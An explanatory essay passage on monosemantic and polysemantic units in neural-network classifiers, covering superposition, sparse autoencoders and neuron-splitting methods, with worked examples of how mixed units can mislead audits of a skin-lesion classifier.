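# Monosemantic and polysemantic features in high-stakes classifiers, and what they mean for auditing

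## How a classifier decides, and why an auditor cares what its units mean

A classifier is a program that sorts cases into categories. It might label a photograph of a mole "cancer" or "no cancer", a job application "interview" or "reject", or a social network post "allowed" or "harmful". Most classifiers for images and text are now neural networks. Engineers choose a network's general form, show it many examples labelled with the right answers, and let a training procedure adjust its internal numbers until its answers mostly match, instead of writing its rules by hand. A network trained this way can become very accurate without anyone knowing what it bases its answers on.

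Often that does not matter much, but it does when an error can seriously harm someone, as in diagnosis, hiring, lending or content moderation. A classifier used for such decisions is called high-stakes, and the people responsible for it usually want an audit, which is a structured check of the model against stated requirements by its developer or an outsider. An auditor can feed the network test cases and count the errors, or can also look at the numbers inside it. Looking inside is only worth the trouble if some of those numbers stand for things a person can recognise, and researchers disagree about how often they do.

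### From pixels to a score

A neural network computes in layers. The first layer takes in the raw input, which for a photograph means the red, green and blue values of every pixel. Each later layer takes in the numbers that the layer before it produced. One such number is a neuron, and a neuron "fires" when its value is high. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, an essay on taking image classifiers apart, describe the arithmetic for InceptionV1, a 2014 network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. Every neuron is a weighted sum of neurons in the previous layer, followed by a step (the "ReLU") that replaces any negative result with zero:

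h = max(0, Σ v_j x_j + c)

Here the x_j are the previous layer's values, and training sets the weights v_j and the constant c. An image network runs the same detector at every position in the picture. The detector taken across all positions is called a channel, and "neuron" in these models usually means the channel.

Stacking these sums in layers lets a network recognize complex objects. In InceptionV1, neurons in the early layers respond to edges and curves, and later ones respond to floppy ears or wheels. One neuron in a middle layer responds to cars, using inputs that detect windows in the upper part of its field of view and wheels in the lower part.

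The final step is simpler than the rest. The classifier multiplies each neuron h_k in its last layer by a weight w_k, adds up the results, and adds a constant b:

score = Σ w_k h_k + b

A classifier with many categories computes one such score for each, which can be thought of as the evidence for that category. With only two categories, it needs just one score, and it flags the case if the score is above a threshold of zero and lets it pass if the score is below. A standard formula, 1/(1 + e^(−score)), turns the score into a probability, so a score of 0 becomes 50%, +1 becomes about 73%, and −2 becomes about 12%.

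Because the last step is a plain sum, anyone with access to the model can see how much each neuron added to a given decision: neuron k contributed w_k h_k. In *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues (2018) extend the idea to earlier layers by multiplying a neuron's value by the rate at which the output changes with that value. In the last layer, that rate is the weight. In earlier layers, the product only approximates the neuron's contribution, and they concede that many methods of this kind may be unreliable.

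Once the auditor has computed the contributions and sorted them, the top line of the list will be something like "neuron 1: +3". The auditor still has to find out what neuron 1 responds to before the audit is finished.

### Units, features and concepts

Here, a concept is a property that people can name and recognise, such as "irregular border". A feature is a property of the input that the network represents internally, whether or not a single neuron carries it. Features need not match concepts exactly. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* describes several floppy-ear detectors in InceptionV1 that seem to differ in how droopy and long the ear is and in what surrounds it. The label "floppy ear" fits all of them but does not capture these differences. Some features may have no everyday name.

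A feature may also be spread across several neurons. A direction is a weighted combination of neurons, treated as a single quantity. A single neuron is the special case in which all the weights but one are zero. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) add a neuron for "black and white" to a neuron for "mosaic", and the combination responds to black-and-white mosaics. Whether single neurons deserve special attention is an empirical question, and the early evidence was mixed. In the experience of Olah and colleagues, random directions often seemed interpretable too, though less often than single neurons. "Unit" here means whatever the auditor inspects, whether a neuron, a direction or something a separate tool has extracted.

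A unit is monosemantic if it stands for one concept, and polysemantic if it stands for several concepts that seem unrelated. AISafety.info, a site that introduces AI safety to newcomers, gives the example of a monosemantic neuron that responds only to grandmothers. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues, 2026) calls polysemantic neurons a key barrier to interpreting large language models.

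These are working definitions, and they depend on what counts as "one concept." *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* (2026) lists five criteria in current use that can give different results for the same unit. Still, a unit isn't polysemantic just because it responds to varied inputs. For example, InceptionV1 has a neuron that fires for dog heads whichever way they face. A dog's left and right profiles share few pixels, but they are clearly related.

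### The neuron for cats and cars

Doubts about whether single neurons can be interpreted are older than the word "polysemantic". *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, an essay on the AI Alignment Forum, traces them to Szegedy and colleagues, who found in 2013 that neurons in image models seemed no more interpretable than random combinations of neurons. The same doubt arose for text models in 2020, when Geva and colleagues found that neurons in a small language model fired on 3.6 identifiable patterns on average.

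The example that people remember came from studying InceptionV1 with a new method. To learn what a neuron responds to, *Feature Visualization* built images from scratch instead of collecting photographs that make the neuron fire. Things that occur together in photographs are hard to tell apart, so a neuron that fires for dogs on leashes might be responding to the dog or to the leash. The procedure starts from random noise, calculates how a small change to each pixel would alter the neuron's value, changes the pixels to raise that value, and repeats. What appears in the final image is there because it made the neuron fire more.

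Generating a single image to activate a neuron tends to produce an extreme example, so if the neuron has two triggers, the image may show only one. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert instead generated several images together and added a reward for differences between them. For one neuron in a late layer, the images showed many kinds of balls, which are varied but coherent. For another, unit 55 of the layer mixed4e, they showed cats, foxes and cars. The researchers concluded that neurons might not be the right units of meaning. They also noted that this reward can introduce unrelated things, such as stray eyes, into the images.

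The name came the next year, when *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* described "poly-semantic" neurons, with "cat" and "car" as the example. In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues then made the claim much more firmly. They reported that unit 55 fires for cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars, and denied that it was responding to anything these have in common. The synthesised images contained cat eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, with no sign of a subtle shared property.

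According to AISafety.info, if the neuron really stood for "sleekness", images made to excite it should sometimes contain other sleek things, such as a snake or a ferret. In experiments of this sort on similar neurons, researchers got only cats and cars.

This is decent evidence against sleekness but weaker evidence against shared properties in general, because it rules out only those whose other instances somebody would notice were missing. The appendix to *Feature Visualization* gives some reason for caution. It reports that neurons that react to several unrelated concepts begin to appear in layer 4d, one layer before the cat and car neuron. In that neuron's own layer, 4e, many neurons react to more than one concept, but the concepts usually look alike. One neuron, for example, responds to both satellite dishes and sombreros. Cammarata, who co-wrote *Zoom In*, has since argued that its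 canonical examples were misread.

In 2020, though, the accepted view was that the mixture of meanings in a neuron was real. Olah and colleagues attributed it to superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons by representing them as overlapping directions. They also explained why this makes the network's workings hard to follow. If a neuron with five meanings feeds into another neuron with five meanings, the one weight between them stands for 25 possible connections, which nobody can consider separately.

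### A mole, some ink and a mixed unit

Cats and cars are harmless. To see what a mixed unit could do to an audit, take an invented classifier for skin lesions with two neurons in its last layer:

score = 1.5·h1 + 1.0·h2 − 2

The classifier flags cancer when its score is above zero. Neuron h2 responds to uneven colour and stays at 0 in all the cases below. Neuron h1 takes the value 2 when the lesion has an irregular border, which is a warning sign of cancer. It also takes the value 2 when there is surgical ink on the skin, even though ink is not a warning sign. If both are present, h1 takes the value 4.

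Suppose a patient has a benign mole with a smooth border, and a surgeon has drawn on the skin next to it. The score is 1.5 × 2 + 0 − 2 = +1, so the classifier flags the mole. An auditor who checks why finds that h1 contributed +3, but h1 also contributes +3 for a lesion with an irregular border. If the auditor has labelled h1 "irregular border" after looking at a few typical photographs, the recorded explanation will be medically plausible but false. The auditor can't use the weight to tell pen marks from an irregular border, because the same weight of 1.5 applies to both.

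Suppose instead that the auditor can rewrite the same classifier with a separate unit for each cue:

score = 1.5·h_border + 1.5·h_ink + 1.0·h2 − 2

Every photograph gets the same score as before, but the auditor can now see the weight on ink and can try an ablation, which means setting a unit to zero (or to its average) and checking how the output changes.

| Photograph | Score | Score with h1 set to zero | Score with only the ink unit set to zero |
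|---|---|---|---|
| Benign mole, no ink | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| Benign mole, ink | +1 | −2 | −2 |
| Irregular border, no ink | +1 | −2 | +1 |
| Irregular border, ink | +4 | −2 | +1 |

Setting the ink unit to zero lowers the inked mole's score from +1 to −2 and leaves the lesions with irregular borders flagged. Setting h1 to zero also clears the inked mole, so an auditor who tested only that photograph might think the problem was solved. But it also clears every lesion whose only warning sign is an irregular border, including some that are cancerous.

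Separate units might come from combining neurons. Suppose the layer has a third neuron, h3, which is 2 for ink and 0 otherwise, and whose weight in the score is zero. Then the direction h1 − h3 is 2 for an irregular border and 0 for ink, and the h1 term in the score can be rewritten without changing its value: 1.5·h1 = 1.5·(h1 − h3) + 1.5·h3.

In this version, ink affects the score through h1, while h3, a perfectly monosemantic ink neuron, has a weight of zero. An auditor who goes through the neurons one at a time will find h3 and may wrongly report that the classifier ignores ink. Switching h3 off would seem to confirm this, since the inked mole still scores +1. Finding a monosemantic unit for a cue does not guarantee that the auditor has found every path by which the cue affects the score.

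### What the auditor is after

An auditor may first want to know which cues drive the classifier's decisions. Even this is laborious on a real network. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* notes that a layer's hundreds of channels can overwhelm a user, and that it would take hours of human auditing to understand the many that affect the output only slightly. An auditor therefore has to choose which channels to examine.

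The auditor usually also suspects that the model uses particular cues it shouldn't. Some cues are forbidden. A hiring model, for example, should not mark people down for their sex, whether the application states it or only hints at it. Other cues are spurious. These cues, called shortcuts, predict the label in the training data but are not sound reasons for the decision. Ink can easily become a shortcut if surgeons mostly mark the lesions that worry them, because ink will then be correlated with cancer in the hospital's photographs and training will reward a network for using it.

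Something close to this has happened with a model for telling moles from melanomas. It rated several benign moles as more dangerous when there were skin markings next to them, and its specificity (the share of benign cases that a classifier correctly lets pass) fell significantly. *Discrimination Between Invasive and In Situ Melanomas Using Clinical Close-Up Images*, a study of a network that tells invasive melanomas from those still confined to the outer skin, cites this result but did not exclude photographs with surgical markings. The paper considers the markings less of a problem for its own data, because surgeons had to remove every lesion in the set anyway and none was benign. It still acknowledges a theoretical risk that the more suspicious-looking lesions were the ones outlined.

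A finding from one clinic may not hold at another. Suppose a clinic photographs 100 benign moles, all with smooth borders and even colour. If its staff put ink on 5 of them, the invented classifier raises 5 false alarms. At a clinic where staff ink 60 out of 100 such moles, it raises 60 with the same weights. A test at the first clinic would show 95% specificity and give little indication that specificity at the second would be 40%. Patients can also differ between clinics. The melanomas in the study just described came mainly from people with fair skin, and not from the face, hands or feet, so evidence about what that network responds to may not apply to darker skin or other parts of the body.

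An auditor who already suspects that a classifier relies on ink can test this without knowing what any unit means, by photographing the same mole before and after someone washes the ink off and comparing the classifier's outputs. Cues that nobody has thought of are harder to find. Readable units are most promising here, because a list of what the classifier responds to might include such cues. Researchers disagree about how far to rely on readable units for this.

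Some researchers think that neurons mix concepts and that an auditor must separate them first. One way to do this is with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a few active entries from a large learned dictionary. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) did this for a small language model in *Towards Monosemanticity*. Cammarata (2026), in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, holds that most single neurons are readable as they stand. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that language-model neurons contribute two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, which supports this view. Others would base an audit on tests of how the classifier behaves when someone changes its inputs or its parts, and would treat a unit's name as a hint about what to test. Some argue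 that builders should make consequential classifiers out of named concepts from the start, so that nobody has to decode them afterwards. However, *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a review of the field, calls it unsettled whether designers should even encourage monosemantic units.

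## The view that units are mixed and must be separated first

The researchers who want auditors to separate units first think a neuron that fires for both cat faces and car fronts usually does so for a reason, though it could be an accident of training. They think the reason would apply to a skin classifier as much as to a program that sorts holiday photographs.

Proponents of this view argue that the world contains far more properties worth detecting than a network has neurons, and that most of these properties are sparse, meaning that they are absent from most inputs. Few photographs contain a floppy ear, for example. A network that gave each property its own neuron would run out of neurons, and most of them would be inactive on any one photograph. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) describes the alternative, superposition, in which the network stores features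 as overlapping directions.

A layer with 500 neurons has room for only 500 directions at exact right angles to one another. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), explains that if the directions only have to be nearly at right angles, the number that fit grows exponentially with the number of neurons. However, features with overlapping directions interfere with one another, so when one is active, the others look slightly active too. Sparsity limits this interference because two rare features are seldom active together, and a ReLU can cut off small false signals.

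Elhage and colleagues suspect that the networks people use are noisy, compressed copies of much larger ones in which every feature has its own neuron. If so, an auditor who inspects neurons needs to separate the features before interpreting them.

### Three features in two numbers

The idea is easiest to check in a model small enough to work out by hand. The toy network of Elhage and colleagues has one job, which is to squeeze a list of feature values into fewer numbers and then get the list back. It multiplies the feature values x by a matrix W to squeeze them, multiplies the result by the same matrix turned on its side (Wᵀ) to expand it again, adds constants b, and applies a ReLU:

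output = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

In an example with three features, two hidden numbers and no b, each feature has an arrow of length 1 in the plane, and the arrows point 120 degrees apart. This arrangement appeared in the trained networks. Each entry of WᵀW is the overlap between two arrows, which is 1 for an arrow with itself and −0.5 for two different arrows. A feature with value 1 therefore adds 1 to its own output and subtracts 0.5 from each of the others.

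| Features present (x) | Hidden numbers (Wx) | Before the ReLU (WᵀWx) | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, −0.5, −0.5) | (1, 0, 0) |
| (1, 1, 0) | (0.5, 0.87) | (0.5, 0.5, −1) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) |
| (1, 1, 1) | (0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |
| (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |

Two numbers can store three features without error if only one feature is present at a time, because the two false readings are then negative and the ReLU replaces them with zero. When two are present, each halves the other's reading. When all three are present, the arrows cancel, and the hidden numbers are the same as for an empty input. Shi and colleagues point out that no decoder can recover the features in this last case, because the network has stored two different inputs identically.

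Both hidden numbers are mixed. The first equals x₁ − 0.5x₂ − 0.5x₃, so it changes whenever any of the three features appears.

Whether sharing units this way is worthwhile depends on how often features coincide. Suppose each feature is present in 1% of inputs, independently of the others. Out of a million inputs, about 29,700 contain at least one feature, and about 300 of those contain two or more, so interference affects about 1% of the non-empty inputs. A network that stored two features perfectly and ignored the third would miss the third in 10,000 inputs. Over the million inputs, the squared errors total about 150 for the triangle and 10,000 for the two-feature network. Training to reduce squared error will therefore strongly favour the mixed units. The advantage shrinks as features become more common. At 10% each, interference affects about 10% of non-empty inputs, and once each feature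 is present in a little under half of all inputs, the two-feature network does better.

Trained networks follow the same pattern. Elhage and colleagues trained a network to represent 20 features of decreasing importance in five hidden dimensions. When the features were always present, it kept the five most important and dropped the rest. As the features became sparser, it stored more of them in overlapping directions, starting with the less important ones. A version without the ReLU never stored features in overlapping directions. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026), which studies the same kind of network with equally important features, distinguishes a partial phase, where features overlap but the network still leaves some out, from a full phase, where it represents all of them.

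An attacker may also be able to exploit interference to fool the network, by slightly activating many overlapping directions so that their small false signals add up at one output. Shi and colleagues report that the toy network's vulnerability to such changes more than tripled as superposition formed. They consider it unresolved how much of the vulnerability of real deep networks comes from this. The researchers who invented the toy network also found it "very unclear what to generalize to real networks" from their results.

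### Which features have to share

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, treat the problem as one of dividing up a budget. They define a feature's capacity as the fraction of a dimension that it has to itself. If w_i is the direction of feature i, and the dot stands for the overlap between two directions, then

C_i = (w_i · w_i)² / Σ_j (w_i · w_j)²

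A feature that overlaps with nothing has a capacity of 1. In the triangle, each feature has a capacity of 1/(1 + 0.25 + 0.25) = 2/3, and the three capacities add up to 2, the number of dimensions. The total can never exceed the number of dimensions, so once it reaches that limit, one feature can gain capacity only if others lose it.

A network with limited capacity does best to give it to whichever feature lowers the error most. In the small network that Scherlis and colleagues analyse, which estimates a weighted sum of squared feature values, this means that features whose importance is above some threshold T get a full dimension each, and features below a second threshold, 2T/(k − 1), get nothing. Features in between share dimensions. Here k is the kurtosis, a statistic that is high when a feature is usually zero and occasionally large. A feature that is present in 1% of inputs, and then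 equally likely to be plus or minus some fixed amount, has a kurtosis of 100, so features like this share dimensions if their importance is between about T/50 and T. If the features are present in a third of inputs, the kurtosis is 3, the two thresholds coincide, and no features share dimensions.

This is only partly reassuring for an auditor. If real classifiers allocate capacity in a similar way, the most important cues will tend to have their own directions, and a cue with no capacity can't influence the decision through that layer. The cues that remain a problem are rare enough to share directions but useful enough for the network to represent. Surgical ink could easily be one of these. But the analysis concerns a very small network with hand-set importances, so it offers only a guess about how a diagnostic network would represent its shortcuts.

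### Mixed neurons without a shortage

A classifier has to compute new features as well as store them, and it is less settled whether networks learn to do this computation in superposition. Shi and colleagues recount how later work undercut one apparent demonstration. Braun and colleagues trained a network with 50 neurons to apply a ReLU to each of 100 sparse features, and it beat a baseline that handled 50 of them perfectly and ignored the rest. Bhagat and colleagues then showed that the training target itself contained some mixing between features. When they removed the mixing, the advantage disappeared. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim later changed the training objective so that it penalized large errors more heavily, and this time the network did share its neurons, with each feature using 5 to 7 neurons and each neuron serving 10 to 12 features. Networks can therefore compute with shared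 neurons, but training may not find that solution.

A mixed neuron doesn't prove superposition either. For example, one feature could raise two neurons equally, while a second raises one and lowers the other by the same amount. Both neurons respond to both features, but the features' directions are at right angles, so adding and subtracting the neurons' activations recovers the features. Similarly, in the invented skin classifier with the extra neuron h3, computing h1 − h3 was enough to isolate the irregular border.

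Mixing can also be left over from the start of training. *What Causes Polysemanticity?* (Lecomte et al., 2024) shows that it can arise even when the network has enough neurons to give each feature its own. A network begins with random weights, so several features may by chance start out closest to the same neuron. Some kinds of training pressure then keep them there.

Bricken and colleagues found another way that neurons can become mixed, which is more worrying for classifiers. Suppose a network with a single on-off neuron must tell apart four equally common features, A, B, C and D, each of which calls for a different answer. If the neuron fires only for A, the network is certain about A and has to guess among three answers the rest of the time. Its average cross-entropy loss, the standard loss for training classifiers, is ¾ × ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires for both A and B, the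 network always has to guess between two answers, and its loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. The mixed neuron gives the lower loss, even though no directions overlap.

*Towards Monosemanticity* describes an earlier attempt to avoid mixed units by training networks without superposition. Neurons still had several meanings in networks where they were rarely active, and even in some where only one could be active at a time. This is largely why the paper separates the units after training instead.

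The evidence from ordinary trained networks is consistent with superposition but does not prove it. Shi and colleagues report that Gurnee and colleagues found three neurons in a language model whose sum picked out one compound word almost perfectly, although each neuron also responded to unrelated phrases. Superposition would produce this pattern, but Gurnee and colleagues did not try to show that the model had more features than neurons. Kong and colleagues split the neurons of several classifiers into a larger number of more sparsely connected neurons, keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed, and accuracy rose. They attribute the gain to fewer collisions between features, although splitting the neurons at random helped nearly as much. According to the survey, nobody has measured how much each cause contributes to the mixed neurons in a trained model.

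I think that the case for separation survives this uncertainty fairly well.

An auditor with a mixed neuron needs units that are less mixed to examine, whatever caused the mixing. A method that allows for more units than neurons can in principle also handle the easier cases, where no more units than neurons are needed.

### How a sparse autoencoder separates features

A sparse autoencoder leaves the classifier as it is and learns to describe what happens inside it. The auditor runs the classifier on a large number of inputs and records the values of all the neurons in one layer each time. Let x now stand for one of these lists of neuron values, and h for the list of latents. The first half of the autoencoder, the encoder, computes the latents from the neurons:

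h = ReLU(W_e(x − b_d) + b_e)

The second half, the decoder, tries to rebuild the neuron values from the latents:

x̂ = W_d h + b_d

Each latent has its own column in W_d, which is its direction. The decoder multiplies each direction by the value of its latent and adds up the results. Together the directions make up the dictionary. Training adjusts both halves to make this quantity small:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖h‖₁

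The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is the sum of the latents, none of which can be negative, times a constant λ that the auditor chooses.

The triangle shows why the second term is necessary. Suppose the hidden numbers are (1, 0) because only the first feature is present. A dictionary containing the three arrows can rebuild them by using the first arrow once, or by using the first arrow twice and the other two once each, since the three arrows add up to zero. Both reconstructions are perfect, but the latents add up to 1 in the first and 4 in the second, so the penalty is smaller for the first, and training favors it over the second. The first is also the true one. With more directions than neurons, there are usually many ways to rebuild the same x, and the autoencoder relies on sparsity to choose between them.

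As a side effect, the penalty makes latents too small. If a latent's right value is 1 and λ is 0.2, the total is lowest when the latent is 0.9. Shi and colleagues describe several designs meant to fix this. Gated autoencoders compute separately whether a latent fires and how strongly, TopK autoencoders drop the penalty and keep only a fixed number of the largest latents, and JumpReLU autoencoders learn a threshold for each latent. These designs can rebuild activations more accurately, but that doesn't necessarily make the latents easier to understand. People who rated latents without knowing which design they came from found those of Gated autoencoders about as interpretable as those of the older kind.

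The auditor also has to choose the size of the dictionary without knowing how many features there are. For a layer of 512 neurons, Bricken and colleagues tried sizes from 512 to 131,072. A small dictionary will leave features out or lump them together, while a large one may split a concept into narrower variants. Large dictionaries also take a lot of compute to train, since one with a hundred latents per neuron has about 20 billion parameters for a layer of 10,000 neurons.

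A latent has no label after training. To label it, someone collects inputs that activate it at different strengths, proposes a description, and checks whether the description predicts how the latent responds to new inputs. A language model can do much of this work. The weaker activations matter because, as Bricken and colleagues warn, many polysemantic neurons look monosemantic if you examine only the inputs that activate them most strongly.

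Latents can also be mixed. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) traces this mathematically to features that often occur together. This is a problem for audits because shortcuts tend to occur with what they predict. If surgeons mostly ink lesions with irregular borders, the autoencoder may put ink and irregular borders into the same latent.

### The 2023 test on a small language model

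*Towards Monosemanticity* is now mainly of historical interest. It studied a language model with a single transformer layer, and researchers have since trained autoencoders with millions of latents on much larger models. But it did a lot to persuade people that mixed units could be separated. One of the model's neurons responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The paper's main autoencoder had 4,096 latents, eight for every neuron.

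Adam Jermyn, a co-author, rated the interpretability of a sample of latents and neurons without knowing which was which. He scored 412 slices of the activation range, from weak to strong, taken from 162 neurons and latents. The scale went up to 14, and the team considered anything above 8 quite interpretable. The median latent scored 12, while the median neuron scored 0, meaning that he could not form a hypothesis about it.

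That is a very large gap, but it comes from a single rater who was also an author, and the scale awarded up to 3 points for specificity, which probably helped narrow latents. The difference was smaller in an automated test, in which Anthropic's model Claude read a description of each unit and guessed which words the unit made more likely in the output. Claude was right 74% of the time for latents and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for random guessing.

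The individual cases are more convincing. One latent responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the word fragments in the training data but 81% of those on which the latent fires. That share is 98% when the latent is strongly active and 25% when it is barely active. Bricken and colleagues found no neuron that matched the latent. The closest one responded to a mixture of languages other than English. When they removed the latent's contribution, the model became worse at predicting Arabic text, so the latent was tracking something the model used. A second model, trained from a different random start, had a latent whose activity correlated with this one's at 0.91.

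An auditor could not have learned how this model handled Arabic by examining any single neuron. The dictionary was incomplete, however. Replacing the layer with the dictionary's reconstruction of it preserved only 79% of the layer's benefit to prediction.

### Splitting one neuron of an image classifier

An auditor who suspects only a few neurons may not need a whole dictionary. Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues (2024) split a single neuron of an image classifier into several "virtual" neurons in *PURE*. They assume that each meaning reaches the neuron by its own route through the layer below, so an auditor can tell the meanings apart by their routes even when the neuron's value doesn't distinguish them.

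The method begins with the 100 images that activate the neuron most. For each image, it estimates how much every neuron in the layer below contributed, again as value times rate of change, where a_i is the lower neuron's value and a_k the chosen neuron's:

R_i = a_i × ∂a_k/∂a_i

This gives a list of contributions for each image. K-means, a standard clustering method, then sorts the lists into groups, and each group becomes a virtual neuron. For a new image, the auditor calculates its list and assigns the image to the nearest group.

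In the invented skin classifier, suppose h1 adds the outputs of a ragged-edge detector and a pen-mark detector. A lesion with a ragged edge gives the contributions (2, 0), and a mole with pen marks gives (0, 2). The value of h1 is 2 in both cases, but the auditor can tell from the contributions which cue was behind a particular decision.

Dreyer and colleagues tested this on three sizes of ResNet, a common image classifier, using the neurons just before the final step. *PURE* split one neuron into lipstick and wild boar, and another into hairy dogs and mazes. To score the splits, they cropped each image to the part that had activated the neuron and compared the crops using CLIP, a network that places similar images close together. Crops should be similar within a virtual neuron and different between virtual neurons. *PURE* scored better than an earlier method that clusters images by all the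 activity in the neuron's own layer. It scored nearly as well as clustering the crops directly with DINOv2, another general-purpose image network, which they treated as the ideal. The results were similar with three, four or five groups instead of two.

The earlier method does worse because it uses everything in the image. For a neuron that responds to vegetation on the horizon, it treats two images as different if one contains an aeroplane and the other a boat. The contributions to that neuron mostly exclude such objects.

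The score depends on CLIP, and no people judged whether the virtual neurons made sense, a limitation acknowledged in the paper. K-means also creates a difficulty for audits because it returns as many groups as the user asks for, even if the neuron has only one meaning, and puts each image in only one group, even if the image contains both cues. An inked lesion with an irregular border gives the contributions (2, 2), exactly halfway between the two groups. Such photographs also give h1 its highest value, so they could fill most of the top 100, and the auditor might never see the two cues separately.

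### From latents to the decision

The full audit that follows from this view has three stages: break the activations into latents, label them, and read how each one affects the decision. The last stage is simple if the auditor works on the layer just before the score. The score is a weighted sum of neurons, and each latent is a direction made of neurons, so the weight of a latent is

weight = Σ_k w_k d_k

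where w_k is the weight of neuron k in the score and d_k is the latent's entry for that neuron.

This solves the puzzle of the skin classifier in which h3 responded only to ink but had a weight of zero. The weights of h1, h2 and h3 were 1.5, 1.0 and 0. Ink raises h1 and h3 equally and does not change h2, so if the autoencoder finds the ink direction, its entries are (1, 0, 1), ignoring the overall scale. The weight of that direction is 1.5 × 1 + 1.0 × 0 + 0 × 1 = 1.5, which is the full effect of ink. Subtracting the latent's contribution lowers both h1 and h3 by 2, and the score of the inked mole falls from +1 to −2, as it should.

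With a real classifier, the auditor would multiply each latent's weight by its value on a large set of cases, sort the latents by how much they changed the scores, and read the labels in order. If a label such as "pen marks" or "women's college" appeared near the top, the auditor would ablate that latent, even if nobody had suspected that cue.

Weights are harder to interpret in earlier layers. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, regard "interference weights", connections that exist only because features overlap, as a central obstacle to understanding a model as a whole instead of one example at a time. A later ReLU may cancel the effect of such a connection, so a weight between two latents in the middle of the network can suggest an influence that never reaches the output. No ReLU comes between the last layer's weights and the score, so an accidental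 weight on ink changes the score as much as a useful one. But by the last layer, the classifier may already have combined ink with other cues into something like "suspicious lesion", and the auditor would have to return to the earlier layers to find the ink feature.

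## The view that single neurons are already readable

The audit just described requires training a second network to read the first. Cammarata thinks this step is mostly unnecessary. He co-wrote *Zoom In* in 2020, but in October 2026 he published an essay withdrawing that paper's best-known evidence. He now argues that the polysemantic neurons in early image models came from ordinary, mostly fixable problems, and that people can read most neurons directly, even in very large models.

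*Explosive Document Claims That AI Is Not What We Think* (Landymore, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, praised the essay and that an OpenAI researcher called it a "major moment in scientific history". Cammarata himself calls the essay informal and a working hypothesis.

Bissell works at Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools and so has a commercial interest in networks being readable. That interest doesn't obviously favour neurons over dictionaries, though. In *Why you should care about AI interpretability*, a talk on the company's Ember product and other applications, Bissell (2025) presented sparse autoencoders as one way to find features.

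Only Cammarata's work on InceptionV1 and newer vision models concerns image classifiers. The rest of the evidence for this view comes from language models, which predict the next word fragment, so it applies only by analogy to a network that classifies scans.

### Two famous examples, read again

Olah and colleagues decided that unit 55 mixed cats with cars largely because the images they synthesised for it contained whiskers, fur and shiny car fronts. In *推翻一切！*, an article for the Chinese technology site Leiphone, Gao Yunyi (高允毅, 2026) explains why Cammarata no longer trusts those images. The training photographs contain many cats and dogs, so a procedure that changes pixels to excite a neuron can produce fur and whiskers even if the neuron responds to something else.

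Cammarata's team changed the procedure by requiring the synthetic image to excite the network in the way real photographs do, and by also looking for images that lower the neuron's value. They concluded that the neuron detects a V shape. Pointed fox faces, the fronts of cars, spurts of flame and the V-shaped water jets of a fireboat all raise its value, while round faces, balls and wheels lower it.

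This is the kind of shared property that the original evidence couldn't rule out. The flames and water jets are good evidence for the new reading because they have nothing to do with cats or cars. Some doubt remains because *Zoom In* also listed cat legs among the triggers, and legs aren't obviously V-shaped. If the new reading is right, a plain drawn V should excite the neuron strongly and a cat with a round face should not.

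The second example is a circuit, a group of connected neurons that perform a task together. In *Zoom In*, a car detector seemed to pass its signal to a set of dog detectors in the next layer. Cammarata and Olah thought this was superposition, with the network storing "car" in a combination of dog detectors so that later neurons could recover it.

This would count as storage only if some later neuron read the combination, and Cammarata now reports that none does. According to Gao, the supposed dog neurons respond to things that face the camera and look the same on both sides. The car signal picks up the information "facing forward" in these neurons, and later layers route it to the circuits that recognise cars. Cammarata never saw another circuit of this kind and knows of no other published example.

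If he is right, the two most famous examples from a real image model do not support the theory of superposition. The mathematics of the toy networks would be unaffected, because it does not depend on those examples.

### The same classifier with better layers

Gao reports that researchers once guessed people could understand about 5% of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer. Cammarata retrained the model at the same size and on the same data, but with newer architectural changes meant to help deep layers learn. He reports that 99 to 100% of the last-layer neurons in the retrained model are easily interpretable. He attributes the old figure to an architecture that made the late layers "overflow" and to weak tools that made the problem look worse.

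He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found all of them broadly readable. Neurons in the small versions covered broader categories. A small network might have one neuron for many kinds of car, where a large one has separate neurons for particular kinds. This is evidence against the idea that a shortage of neurons makes networks combine unrelated things in one neuron, since the small versions should then have had many such neurons.

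Gao describes a harsher test in which Cammarata cut one layer from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. All ten neurons were readable. One responded to curves and rings, replacing ten earlier detectors for curves at different angles. Two others responded to round shapes.

The harsher test is weaker evidence about superposition than the range of sizes is, because the layer is early and almost every photograph contains curves. The toy networks of Elhage and colleagues didn't overlap common features either, so ten broad, clean neurons are roughly what the theory of superposition would predict too. Late layers are a better place to look for superposition because they represent rarer features.

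An auditor can't usually swap a classifier's architecture for a more readable one, so it matters how many existing networks are like the retrained model. Gao reports that Cammarata's team could read more than 99% of last-layer neurons in modern designs such as ConvNeXt, and Cammarata has said that networks that perform better tend to be easier to interpret. However, ResNets are newer than InceptionV1 and were designed to help deep layers learn better, yet Dreyer and colleagues still found a ResNet neuron that responded to both lipstick and wild boar. Unless the two have something in common that nobody has noticed, as cats and cars may, some fairly modern classifiers still contain neurons that respond to unrelated things.

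### How a neuron picks up new meanings

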